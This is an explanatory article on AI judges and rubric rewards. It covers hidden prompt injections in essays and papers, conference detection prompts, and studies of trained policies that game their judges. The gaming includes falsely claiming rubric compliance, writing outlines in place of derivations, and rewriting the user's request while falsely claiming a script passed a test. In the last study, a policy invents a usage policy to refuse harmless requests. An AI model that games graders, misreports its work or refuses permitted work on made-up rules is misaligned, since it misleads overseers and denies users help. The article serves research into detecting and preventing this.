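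Judges that resisted almost never reported the attempt. The frontier models mentioned an injection in 1.4% of gradings. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of them, did so in 0.1%, and GPT-4o mini never did. The models mentioned 4.1% of injections in the middle of a paper but 0.1% of those at either edge. They also mentioned concise injections more often than verbose ones (2.3% against 0.6%), perhaps because the verbose ones included an instruction not to mention them. If so, the models followed that instruction while refusing the rest. A teacher who gets back a normal-looking grade has no sign that the student tried to cheat, so Wanjura and colleagues suggest having another model review the gradings when the stakes are high.

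The tests used only simple plain-text injections, and the wording wasn't refined against any judge. A student with one essay to hand in might do no better, but someone with unlimited access to the judge, or a policy in training, might find more effective wording.

### Why results from older and smaller judges don't carry over

Several other experiments found much larger effects. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports that an injection raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points, and by as many as 16, on a 27-point scale. The grading prompt had no protection, and the paper presents the result as a reason to add some. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested accepted every paper containing a favourable injection and rejected every paper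 containing a hostile one.

Such figures don't generalize to all AI judges. Given the same papers with the same injections, GPT-4o mini awarded nearly 20 extra points, while Claude Opus 4.5 awarded almost no extra points. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 likewise resisted the demands that had swayed GPT-3.5-turbo.

However, a model's age and size are only a rough guide to how well it resists injected instructions. In the 2025 review study, two fairly old open models, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 70B, barely reacted to the injections. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that the strongest wording nearly decided the outcome by itself with Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model from the same generation as Gemini 3 Pro, although weaker wordings had much less effect. A model that resists one wording may also fail to resist another. GPT-4 ignored the blunt demand in 2023, but the imitation of a finished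 grading then worked on it every time.

Advice about where in a document injections are most effective doesn't transfer between models either. In the Wharton study, injections at the end of a paper worked best on Gemini 3 Flash and had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), which covered 1,441 papers, found the strongest effects on the first and last pages, with the first slightly stronger. Repeating the injection added little. A developer who protected a judge by checking only the last page would be relying on behavior specific to one model.

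The studies also measure different things. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* reports that a hidden instruction raised the average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21. A rise that small can still carry many papers over a threshold, so it can't be compared directly with a jump to 100% acceptance. The results also depend on how the judge scores papers without an injection. Models in the 2025 review study already leaned towards acceptance, and a judge that accepts nearly everything can't show much effect from a favourable injection. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* warns that the baseline can also exaggerate an effect. Llama 3.3 70B gave so few papers low scores that a handful of changes among them produced extreme percentages.

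The encouraging Wharton results also cover only particular models from around the start of 2026, so anyone relying on a different judge, including a newer one, would have to test it. Results from small judges remain directly relevant to anyone who still uses one, which is tempting when a training run needs a very large number of gradings.

### Papers with messages for AI reviewers

In peer review, researchers read a colleague's manuscript and advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. There are too few reviewers for the number of papers, and some reviewers paste manuscripts into a chatbot, often against the rules. The chatbot then acts as a judge, so authors have a reason to hide instructions to it in their manuscripts.

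Hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers seems to have begun as a way to warn people about the weakness. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces it to a social media post by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper by Rui Ye and colleagues that December. By the following summer, authors were using the technique in their own papers. According to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025), the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported on 1 July 2025 on a search of preprints, which are manuscripts posted online before formal review. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, mostly in computer science. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking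 University and Columbia University. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white text or a tiny font, and told the AI to praise the paper or not to mention its weaknesses.

The authors who spoke to Nikkei disagreed about whether they had done wrong. A co-author at KAIST called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning. A co-author at Waseda defended it as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences ban AI reviewing, so on this view the text could affect only reviewers who were already breaking the rules.

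The Waseda defence fails because of how the instructions were worded. A trap for lazy reviewers has to leave a trace that an editor can recognise, but a request for praise produces a favourable review that looks like any other, so the reviewer goes unnoticed and the author benefits. Zhicheng Lin makes much the same argument in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, a 2025 commentary that treats the practice as a new form of research misconduct. Lin also cautions that finding such text in a manuscript doesn't show how often it changed a review.

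ICML's organisers took a similar position in a July 2025 statement on the conference's *Publication Ethics* page. They called it misconduct to hide a prompt to obtain a favourable review, even though their reviewers weren't allowed to use language models for reviews. They compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. They had found a handful of cases among papers already accepted for that year's conference. With the meeting about a week away, they judged rejection too severe, so they contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board.

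Hidden instructions have since turned up in journals. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* for breaching its editorial policies. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) adds that the authors admitted inserting the text into a revised version, in white one-point type in the data availability statement. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case. Nick Brown, who investigates errors and fraud in research, found an instruction inside a figure in a preprint, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The journal version no longer had it. Brown needed only a search engine and a PDF reader's find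 function, so this kind of concealment works mainly because few people look.

### Organisers who hide text of their own

ICML's 2025 statement allowed hidden text only for detecting AI-written reviews. The conference tried this on a large scale for its 2026 meeting. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), describes two sets of rules. One banned language models from reviewing altogether, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rules had to work under the ban.

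For each submission, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to use both in the review. A reviewer who wrote the review without AI would never see the instruction. Because the phrases were drawn at random, a human reviewer who used ten phrases from the dictionary would include the paper's two with a probability of about (10/170,000)², or roughly one in 300 million. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, among all those under the ban, at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text.

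They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that breaking the policy could lead to rejection. The true number of violations was probably higher, since a reviewer could escape detection by finding the instruction or rewriting the chatbot's text. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases.

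In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the organisers' hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but the frontier models in the Wharton study mostly ignored the hidden instructions they were given. One likely reason is that an honest review can include two particular phrases but can't give full marks to a mediocre paper. If so, the Wharton judges had learned to refuse a blatant demand but may still follow subtler instructions in the text they grade. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in task and wording.

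NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, and met more resistance. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes instructions to use certain stock phrases, meant to reveal AI use, that a human might well write. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey saw the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the reviewers' copy of her own. These fixed phrases are weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs, though the NeurIPS committee declined to discuss its method in detail.

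Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover converted a manuscript to a Word document, which made the hidden text visible. He assumed the paper's authors had planted it and rejected the paper, then withdrew the flag when he found the same kind of text in a second paper. The committee has told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise individual papers, but Auer suspects others have made the same mistake without realising it. He also objects to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of colleagues who paste in a chatbot's review.

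## Models trained on rubrics that learn to claim they meet them

In the earlier experiments, people wrote the false claims and inserted them into finished work. In 2026, two research teams trained models with rubric rewards and found that some of the models had begun making such claims themselves. One model got high scores for describing derivations it hadn't written. Another added so many remarks to its answers that it broke the user's instructions, sometimes while claiming to have followed them.

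### How one sentence earns credit several times

Wang and colleagues, in *OPD Before RL*, write the rubric score as a formula:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each g is 1 if the judge marks that criterion true and 0 if not. Serious faults, which have negative weights, can push the score below zero.

The rubric for the question about the pH of water has three criteria, weighted 10, 9 and 4. A policy that writes only that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and isn't always 7 earns 10/23, or 0.43. It could then add a sentence falsely claiming that the response also explains the heat absorbed when water splits and covers how to report a pH value. If the judge accepts this, it marks both remaining criteria as met, and the reward rises to 23/23. The false sentence adds 13 points, more than the 9 that a correct explanation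 of the heat would have added. A vaguer claim that the response meets every requirement might work on any rubric, including one the policy has never seen.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why training favours criteria that are easy to satisfy. The expected reward is the sum, over all criteria, of each criterion's share of the weight times the probability that the policy satisfies it, with no term for difficulty. In a medical rubric, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn as much as a reminder to stay hydrated, although only the first takes clinical reasoning. Claiming to meet the criteria is easier still, because it takes no knowledge of the subject and can raise several of the probabilities at once.

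Not every judge rewards an answer for merely claiming to meet the rubric, though. When the researchers altered answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward considerably, but naming only the topic did not raise it.

### Two models trained with the same judge

Wang and colleagues compared two ways to prepare a small model for reinforcement learning, a stage that researchers call a warm start. The students were small open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. Each learned from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric, though the student never could. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher wrote complete answers and the student imitated them. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both kinds of student then went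 through the same reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

On a set of science questions called RubricHub Science, the two models had diverged sharply by step 600 of reinforcement learning:

| | Warm start by fine-tuning | Warm start by distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged for claims of correctness or compliance | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score from the training judge | 0.830 | 0.894 |
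| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

A search for keywords and phrases flagged some responses. The same judge then regraded them under new instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote supporting text. The other responses kept their original scores.

The regrading covered 3,082 of the fine-tuned model's 4,096 responses. The rest kept their scores, so the 0.426 fall in the overall average came entirely from the flagged responses, which must have lost an average of about 0.57. That is over half of the maximum reward, and it had depended on the judge accepting the self-descriptions in these responses.

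The distilled model's figures are less informative than they look because the judge regraded only 1.7% of its responses. Regrading so few could hardly have changed the average, and a shortcut that used none of the listed phrases would have kept its full score. A separate test on 500 held-out questions provides better evidence, because GPT-4o-mini graded every response and discounted shortcuts. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.829 on that test after reinforcement learning, the highest of any method.

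But the fine-tuned model of the same size scored 0.815 in that test, far from a collapse to 0.404. The two comparisons used different judges and questions, and possibly different stages of training. The size of the collapse probably depends on such details, so 0.404 shouldn't be taken as the true quality of models trained this way.

The inflated scores also made the reward less useful for further training. At step 600, all eight of the fine-tuned model's responses got full marks in 41.2% of the groups. In those groups, the rubric score couldn't favour a real derivation over a description of one. (A penalty for length, or some other part of the reward, could still separate them.)

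### Full marks for a derivation that wasn't there

One question asked for a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each possible state of a physical system at a given temperature. It also asked for the partition function, the sum used to make those probabilities add up to one. The particles had to stay a minimum distance apart, which complicated the problem by ruling out some arrangements.

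The fine-tuned model wrote that its response presented the count of arrangements first, then the partition function, then the final distribution, but it gave no derivation. It also described the response as factual, clearly labelled, at least 7,000 words long and in line with the rubric, and the judge gave the response a score of 1.000.

The claim about length can't have been true of any response the judge read. By default, the judge could take in at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, including the question and the rubric. A word count would have shown that the claim was false.

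The distilled model wrote out the partition function, restricted it to arrangements with the required spacing, and gave the probability of each configuration. This response scored 0.648. If both responses had come from one policy in the same group, training would have pushed that policy towards the response without the formulas.

### What the teacher may have taught

Wang and colleagues suspect that the student learned to claim compliance from the teacher's answers. They had instructed the teacher to maximise the rubric score when it wrote answers for fine-tuning, so those answers may have contained such claims alongside real content. Reinforcement learning would then have amplified the claims whenever the judge wrongly counted them as evidence. Distillation doesn't train the student to reproduce the teacher's complete answers, so it may pass on fewer of these claims.

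This is plausible, but the instructions to the teacher only partly support it, because they also prohibited mentioning the rubric, points or scoring. A teacher could follow them and still remark that its answer was complete and well organised, but explicit references to the rubric are harder to attribute to the teacher. Counting both kinds of remark in the teacher's answers would test this directly.

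A second run complicates this account. This time the teacher was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, without being told to maximise the score. During reinforcement learning, the student fine-tuned on those answers learned a different shortcut, which was to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example of wear and to discuss the effect on performance, but it did neither itself, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

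By step 896, a search for responses with at least five bullet points of this kind flagged 42.6% of that model's output. The search can also catch legitimate advice, so not every flagged response was a hack. Regrading cut the model's average from 0.677 to 0.362. The distilled model again showed little of the behaviour.

The instruction to maximise the score may have affected which shortcut the model found, but removing it didn't produce an honest model. Fine-tuning itself may also matter. On health questions, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned students chose their next tokens with less variety than distilled ones. This could leave reinforcement learning with fewer good answers to find and make the model more likely to learn an easy shortcut, but that is a guess the experiment doesn't test.

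A model can also learn to claim that it meets a rubric without imitating a teacher that has seen the rubric. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, by reinforcement learning with rubrics about following instructions. Early in the experiments, the model began adding statements that it had followed every instruction or that its response was perfect, and these misled the judge.

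### Claims that break the user's instructions

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) observed the same habit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its effect on the answers. They trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning with different judges. Two of the judges, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, were existing pairwise judges that write a rubric for each request. The other two were versions of Liu and Wang's own judge, ReVeR, which scores each response alone and can run code.

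They then tested the trained policies on two sets of requests with constraints that a program can check. The first two columns of figures count responses among 541 from IFEval, and the last comes from 1,200 responses on MulDimIF:

| Judge used in training | Ends with a summary or self-assessment | Of these, explicitly claims compliance | Capitalisation constraints failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10 | 1 | 4% |
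| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 34% |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 63% |
| ReVeR, first version | 15 | 2 | 7% |
| ReVeR, second version | 23 | 2 | 4% |

The base model already made one explicit claim in 541 responses, so training had something to amplify.

A program checks responses in IFEval, so claiming compliance can't raise the score, and the extra text can lower it. Suppose a user asks for a reply entirely in lower case, and the policy writes one but then adds a normally capitalised sentence saying that it followed the instructions. The capital letters in that sentence break the instruction, which makes the claim false.

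Comparing IFEval's strict and loose scores shows this damage. Under strict scoring, the base model met every constraint in 72.1% of requests, and the policy trained with Rubric-ARM did so in 63.4%. With loose scoring, which also tests each response without its first line, without its last line, and without bold or italic markers, the trained policy reached 75.4% and the base model 74.5%. Many of the trained policy's answers therefore failed strict scoring only because it had added an opening line, a closing line or formatting markers.

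Compliance claims were only part of that material. The policy opened 117 responses with a heading or a bold line, compared with 17 for the base model. Rubric-RM's policy made almost no explicit compliance claims on IFEval but still failed a third of the capitalisation constraints, so formatting habits can cause similar failures.

A developer who relied on a different judge could have missed this. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, the policy trained with Rubric-ARM scored 62.0, 9.1 points above the base model. Adjusting for style reduced the gain to 2.5 points. Rubric-ARM also had not looked riskier than Rubric-RM beforehand. It averaged 66.3% across eleven tests of whether a judge picks the better of two finished responses, while Rubric-RM averaged 63.9%.

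How the policy learns from the judge also seems to matter. Liu and Wang also used Rubric-ARM to select good and bad responses in advance, then trained a policy on that fixed set of pairs. Strict accuracy on IFEval rose slightly, to 73.9%. With a fixed set, the policy is never rewarded for a new closing sentence it produces, so training can't reinforce that sentence. However, Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so another run with Rubric-ARM might have turned out better or worse.

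### Rules against self-praise

Developers had seen this behaviour before 2026, and they first responded by penalising the praise. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model called Rubicon quickly learned to exploit particular criteria in early training runs. The researchers examined responses with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a filter for later training.

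The filter checks for praise of the user's question at the start of a response, and for praise of the response itself anywhere in it. A response that contains either gets a score of zero. The filter's instructions are a prompt, so a language model applies them, although Huang and colleagues call the filter deterministic. The model has to distinguish a sentence that calls the response objective from one that calls physics objective, since only the first is self-praise. Huang and colleagues report that training ran longer and more stably after they added the filter, which is indirect evidence that it worked.

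Moonshot, a Chinese company, used similar rules for its model Kimi K2. According to the blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, one rule banned opening compliments. Another banned any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request, but allowed plain descriptions of the content. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the model ranked first among open models on a leaderboard of blind human votes in July 2025.

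The second rule covers true claims as well as false ones. Moonshot acknowledged that its rules encouraged the model to sound confident even when a question was ambiguous or subjective, partly because they discouraged it from qualifying its answers.

Even one sentence of self-praise gets a score of zero because a small deduction can still leave the response better off with a false claim than without it. In the water example, if the rubric takes off 5 points for self-praise, the response with the false claim still scores (23 − 5) ÷ 23, or 0.78. Without the claim it scores 0.43. The deduction would have to exceed 13 points for the claim to lower the score, and a claim that earned credit on more criteria would need a larger one.

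*AdvancedIF* reaches a similar result by dropping the weighted sum. The reward is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, and every rubric includes two extra criteria. One requires a clean response without artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation, and the other requires the last sentence to be complete. A response that praises itself therefore gets a reward of 0 if the judge notices the self-praise.

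The researchers conclude that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison and one printed example. In the example, a user asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the criteria just wrote five jokes. The model trained without them followed almost every joke with a note on the requirements it met, then revised the set and repeated it.

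They also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. This could help against false claims in general, including ones the added criteria don't mention.

A ban on self-praise targets a response's wording but doesn't address missing content. The outlines about solid-state drives praised nothing, so a filter for self-praise would have let them through. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that no rubric written before training can anticipate everything a policy will try. During training, they have a language model compare the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version and write new criteria based on the differences.

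This could catch a new trick as it spreads, but only if the comparing model recognises it as a trick. Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics, but these are general improvements in quality and don't isolate the effect on self-praise.

### Judges that require evidence

Another approach is to let the policy make claims about its response but give no credit for them. *OPD Before RL* regraded responses this way. For each criterion about content, the judge had to quote the text that satisfied it. A check then removed credit if the quotation was missing, or was only a heading or a request for the content.

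Regrading by the judge lowered the fine-tuned model's average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it only a little further, to 0.404. So the judge could usually tell a claim from a derivation once it had to look for a derivation. The new prompt both prohibited credit for bare claims and required quotations, so the result doesn't show which change had the larger effect.

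Wang and colleagues' version for GPT-4o-mini is more careful. It gives the judge the response with numbered lines, and a script checks that every quotation matches its line exactly. The judge returns two verdicts on each criterion, one that an ordinary judge would give and one that excludes shortcuts. The judge must not penalise real content for being next to a self-congratulatory sentence. This rule avoids a problem with Huang and colleagues' filter, which gives a good answer zero if it contains one line of praise.

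Quotations have limits as evidence. Some criteria concern the whole response, such as its organisation, and no single line can prove them, so the prompt exempts them from quotation. An exact quotation also proves only that the text exists, so a derivation with a wrong sign can be quoted as easily as a correct one. Wang and colleagues used this kind of judge only to grade responses from models they had trained with the ordinary judge. A policy trained against the quoting judge might learn to write derivations, or only lines that look like parts of one.

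Code is better evidence than a quotation for anything countable. Liu and Wang let their judge, ReVeR, write and run short Python programs. In one test, a user asked for a college recommendation in which the letter p appeared at least 15 times. One response contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR counted them with a program and preferred the response with 16 in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had written the same rule into its rubric but preferred the response with 13 every time. When the responses were shown in one order, it found that only the response with 13 met the rule. When the order was reversed, it found that neither did but that the response with 13 came closer.

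ReVeR also stops strength in one area from making up for a broken requirement. It divides criteria into hard rules, each worth 0 or 1, and principles, each scored from 0 to 100:

score = (hard rules met) + (average principle score ÷ 101)

The second term is always less than 1. The response with 16 p's met three hard rules and scored 10 on the single principle, for a total of 3.10. The other response met two rules and scored 0, for a total of 2.00. Even if praise had raised its principle score to 100, its total would have been only 2.99. But the judge decides whether some hard rules are met by reading the response, so a false claim to have met one of them could still earn a full point.

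*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses programs to check criteria wherever possible. It gives the judge only the material needed for each criterion, which might prevent the judge from seeing a closing claim while checking something else.

ReVeR's third difference is how it writes the rubric. Many systems learn to write criteria by comparing a preferred response with a rejected one. The rubric can then omit a requirement that both responses meet or both miss, because it doesn't distinguish them. Liu and Wang instead trained a model to derive criteria from the request alone. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. ReVeR's rubric required a response to ask for the missing details or state its assumptions. Rubric-ARM's rubric required it to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although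 the user hadn't mentioned an annual amount.

On requests with explicit instructions, ReVeR's criteria matched those of human experts with an F1 score of 46.3%, compared with 34.9% for Rubric-ARM. ReVeR's score fell to 38.1% after further training that rewarded the rubric writer for criteria that distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones. General qualities such as accuracy replaced specific demands such as writing entirely in Spanish. A compliance claim could probably satisfy a general criterion more easily than a specific one, but the policy trained with these vaguer rubrics still made only two explicit claims on IFEval.

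It isn't clear which of ReVeR's features, if any, kept its policies from making compliance claims. ReVeR differs from Rubric-ARM in its rubrics, its use of code and its pointwise scoring. Rubric-RM has none of these features, yet its policy made only one explicit claim. Training with ReVeR didn't produce the habit in two runs, but this doesn't show that ReVeR's design prevents it.

Developers can also watch for the problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger reference judge every 20 steps, on questions unlike those used in training, and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the reference judge rejects. That share should rise if the policy is learning to make convincing false claims.

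Better evidence can correct only the judge's mistakes about whether a response meets the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which checks the training judge against stronger reference judges, reports a further failure that occurs even when strong judges apply the criteria. The trained model beat the model it started from when judges used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model when they compared whole responses. The rubric omitted qualities such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness, which declined during training.

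## A model that invented a policy forbidding the question

Checking a training judge against a stronger reference judge helps only if the trained model's tricks fail on the reference judge. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University trained a small model that got high scores from both judges. It refused harmless requests, citing a usage policy it had made up, and then praised the refusal as if someone else were grading it.

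### Small judges that imitate a large one

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because they could read that reasoning. They had it score about 164,000 responses to ordinary chatbot requests and used the results to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The responses came from existing chat models, so they probably included few attempts to manipulate a judge.

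Some of the small judges learned to output a score straight away. The reasoning judges, as the paper calls the rest, learned to think first. They began by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching its score:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² ÷ 81

Scores run from 0 to 9, so 81 is the largest possible squared error. A judge that was three points off got 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89, and a judge that gave no valid score got −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly. After distillation alone, 5–10% of their outputs were malformed.

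Liu and colleagues then trained chat-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps, with rewards from the small judges. The reference judge was not used for training and only scored the models' responses to 1,000 held-out requests at intervals.

Almost every policy ended up with nearly full marks from the judge that trained it. When that judge didn't reason, the reference judge's scores peaked and then fell, which is what reward hacking usually looks like. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Penalising the policy for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the team tried.

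With the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the training had worked very well.

### What the policy wrote

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 training steps with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy replied that the platform's rules didn't allow it to write text of any kind, and offered to help with something else. It then added a line marking the end of its response, but kept writing. The text after that line reads like a grader's notes approving the refusal for giving a clear reason and offering alternatives.

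The model then stated its rule, which it had invented to fit the request. The rule banned essays, personal development plans and texts of 350 words, along with questions about which habits to change. The rest of the output repeated that the user had broken the rule and that the refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the model's outputs and found this strategy throughout.

The reference judge gave this response a score of 9. Its reasoning treated the invented rule as real, concluded that a refusal was therefore the right answer, and repeated the model's praise for the refusal almost word for word. It also noted that the response contained no adversarial content.

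A bare refusal should have scored badly, because the prompt told the judge to prioritize following the user's instruction. But if the invented rule were real, refusing would be correct and writing the essay would be a violation. The passage after the end marker then appears to be a second source confirming the rule. The model also doesn't need to know anything about the subject, since it can write a rule against any request by copying words from it.

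Developers train chat models to refuse requests that break a usage policy, which may explain both why the model invented such a policy and why the judge accepted it. A judge built from a chat model has learned that some refusals are right. A model that starts as a chat model will probably refuse occasionally even before further training, and reinforcement learning can then make those refusals more common if the judge rewards them.

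### Warnings that didn't help

Policies in a preliminary study had produced adversarial text, so the judge's prompt included defences from the start of training. The prompt marked where the response began and ended, and it had a rule, labelled important, that the judge should check whether the response was crafted to get a high score and, if so, treat it as very poor.

When the invented policies still appeared, Liu and colleagues changed the prompt's format, wording and structure. They also added rules against this pattern, including some in the system prompt, which carries the developer's instructions. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to prioritize those instructions and to resist prompt injection. After several attempts, they still could not get the judge to detect the strategy.

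The original warnings may have influenced what the policy learned. Any trick they helped the judge detect would have earned a low score, so training would have favoured text that got past them. The policy could not have learned to evade the later warnings, which were added after training, so their failure is more surprising. They may have failed because a warning about manipulative text applies only once the judge flags possible manipulation. In the essay example, the judge had already classified the refusal as legitimate by the time it assessed the question.

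### Transfer to GPT-4.1

Liu and colleagues next ran the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative writing requests and 500 hard ones, mostly technical. The judge was GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. It compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, so a score of 50% means a draw with the baseline. The table also includes a second Llama policy, which the team trained with a pairwise judge.

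| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

On creative writing, the model that invented rules placed just behind o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. It scored lower on hard prompts, at 39.1%, but Nemotron, a model nearly nine times its size and built on the same Llama series, scored 8.2%. So the strategy seems to have worked on hard prompts too, though less often.

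Two differences between the halves of the benchmark might explain the gap. On hard prompts, GPT-4.1 is instructed to write its own answer before it judges, and a judge that has just solved a coding problem may be less likely to accept that a rule forbids solving it. The baseline is also a stronger model on hard prompts (o3-mini) than on creative writing (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Liu and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

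These scores include the benchmark's style correction, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The correction raised the creative writing score of the model that invented rules from 85.6% to 89.6%, so it did not help expose the strategy.

### Adding requirements that only one answer could meet

Training with a pairwise judge produced a different strategy. For each request, the model wrote eight responses, and the judge, built on Qwen3-8B, compared every pair. A response's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The 28 comparisons yield 28 wins regardless of quality, so the average reward in a group is always one half, and a response can gain only if others lose.

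The policy learned to redefine the task. In one benchmark example, the user asked for a Python script that takes a video file and saves a screenshot every ten seconds. The policy wrote a short script, then restated the request with requirements the user had never made: two particular headings, a certain last word, and the exact script it had just written. It then answered this altered request, declared the answer complete, and added dozens of lines announcing the end of the text, the session or the conversation. Among those lines, it repeated the altered request several times, formatted like a message from the user.

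GPT-4.1 mistook the additions for part of the user's request. As instructed, it first wrote its own answer, which copied the policy's script under the two headings and ended with the required word. It then marked down the rival, o3-mini, for using a different script and the wrong format, although o3-mini had done what the user asked and included explanations and instructions for use. GPT-4.1 judged the policy's response significantly better, the strongest verdict available.

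The policy's script would not have run because it calls a screenshot function that MoviePy, the video library it relies on, doesn't have. The response nevertheless stated that the script had passed a test on a Mac. Running the code would have exposed both errors, but GPT-4.1 had only the text, and by then it was checking that text against the wrong request.

It is normally sensible for a judge to write its own answer first, but here the response had altered the question before GPT-4.1 wrote its answer. That may be why this policy scored 86.2% on hard prompts, while the other scored 39.1%. Without style correction, it scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, ahead of every other model on both lists.

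### Why some tricks also fooled the reference judge

Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary responses doesn't explain which small judges produced these policies. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table gives the results for pointwise judges:

| Small judge | Agreement | What happened to the policies' reference scores |
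|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, distilled from brief reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, distilled from medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but lower on average than with long reasoning |
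| 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled from long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge did, yet the policies trained against it fooled only that judge. The two 4-billion-parameter judges in the table agreed with gpt-oss-120b to nearly the same degree, but only one of them learned from its reasoning.

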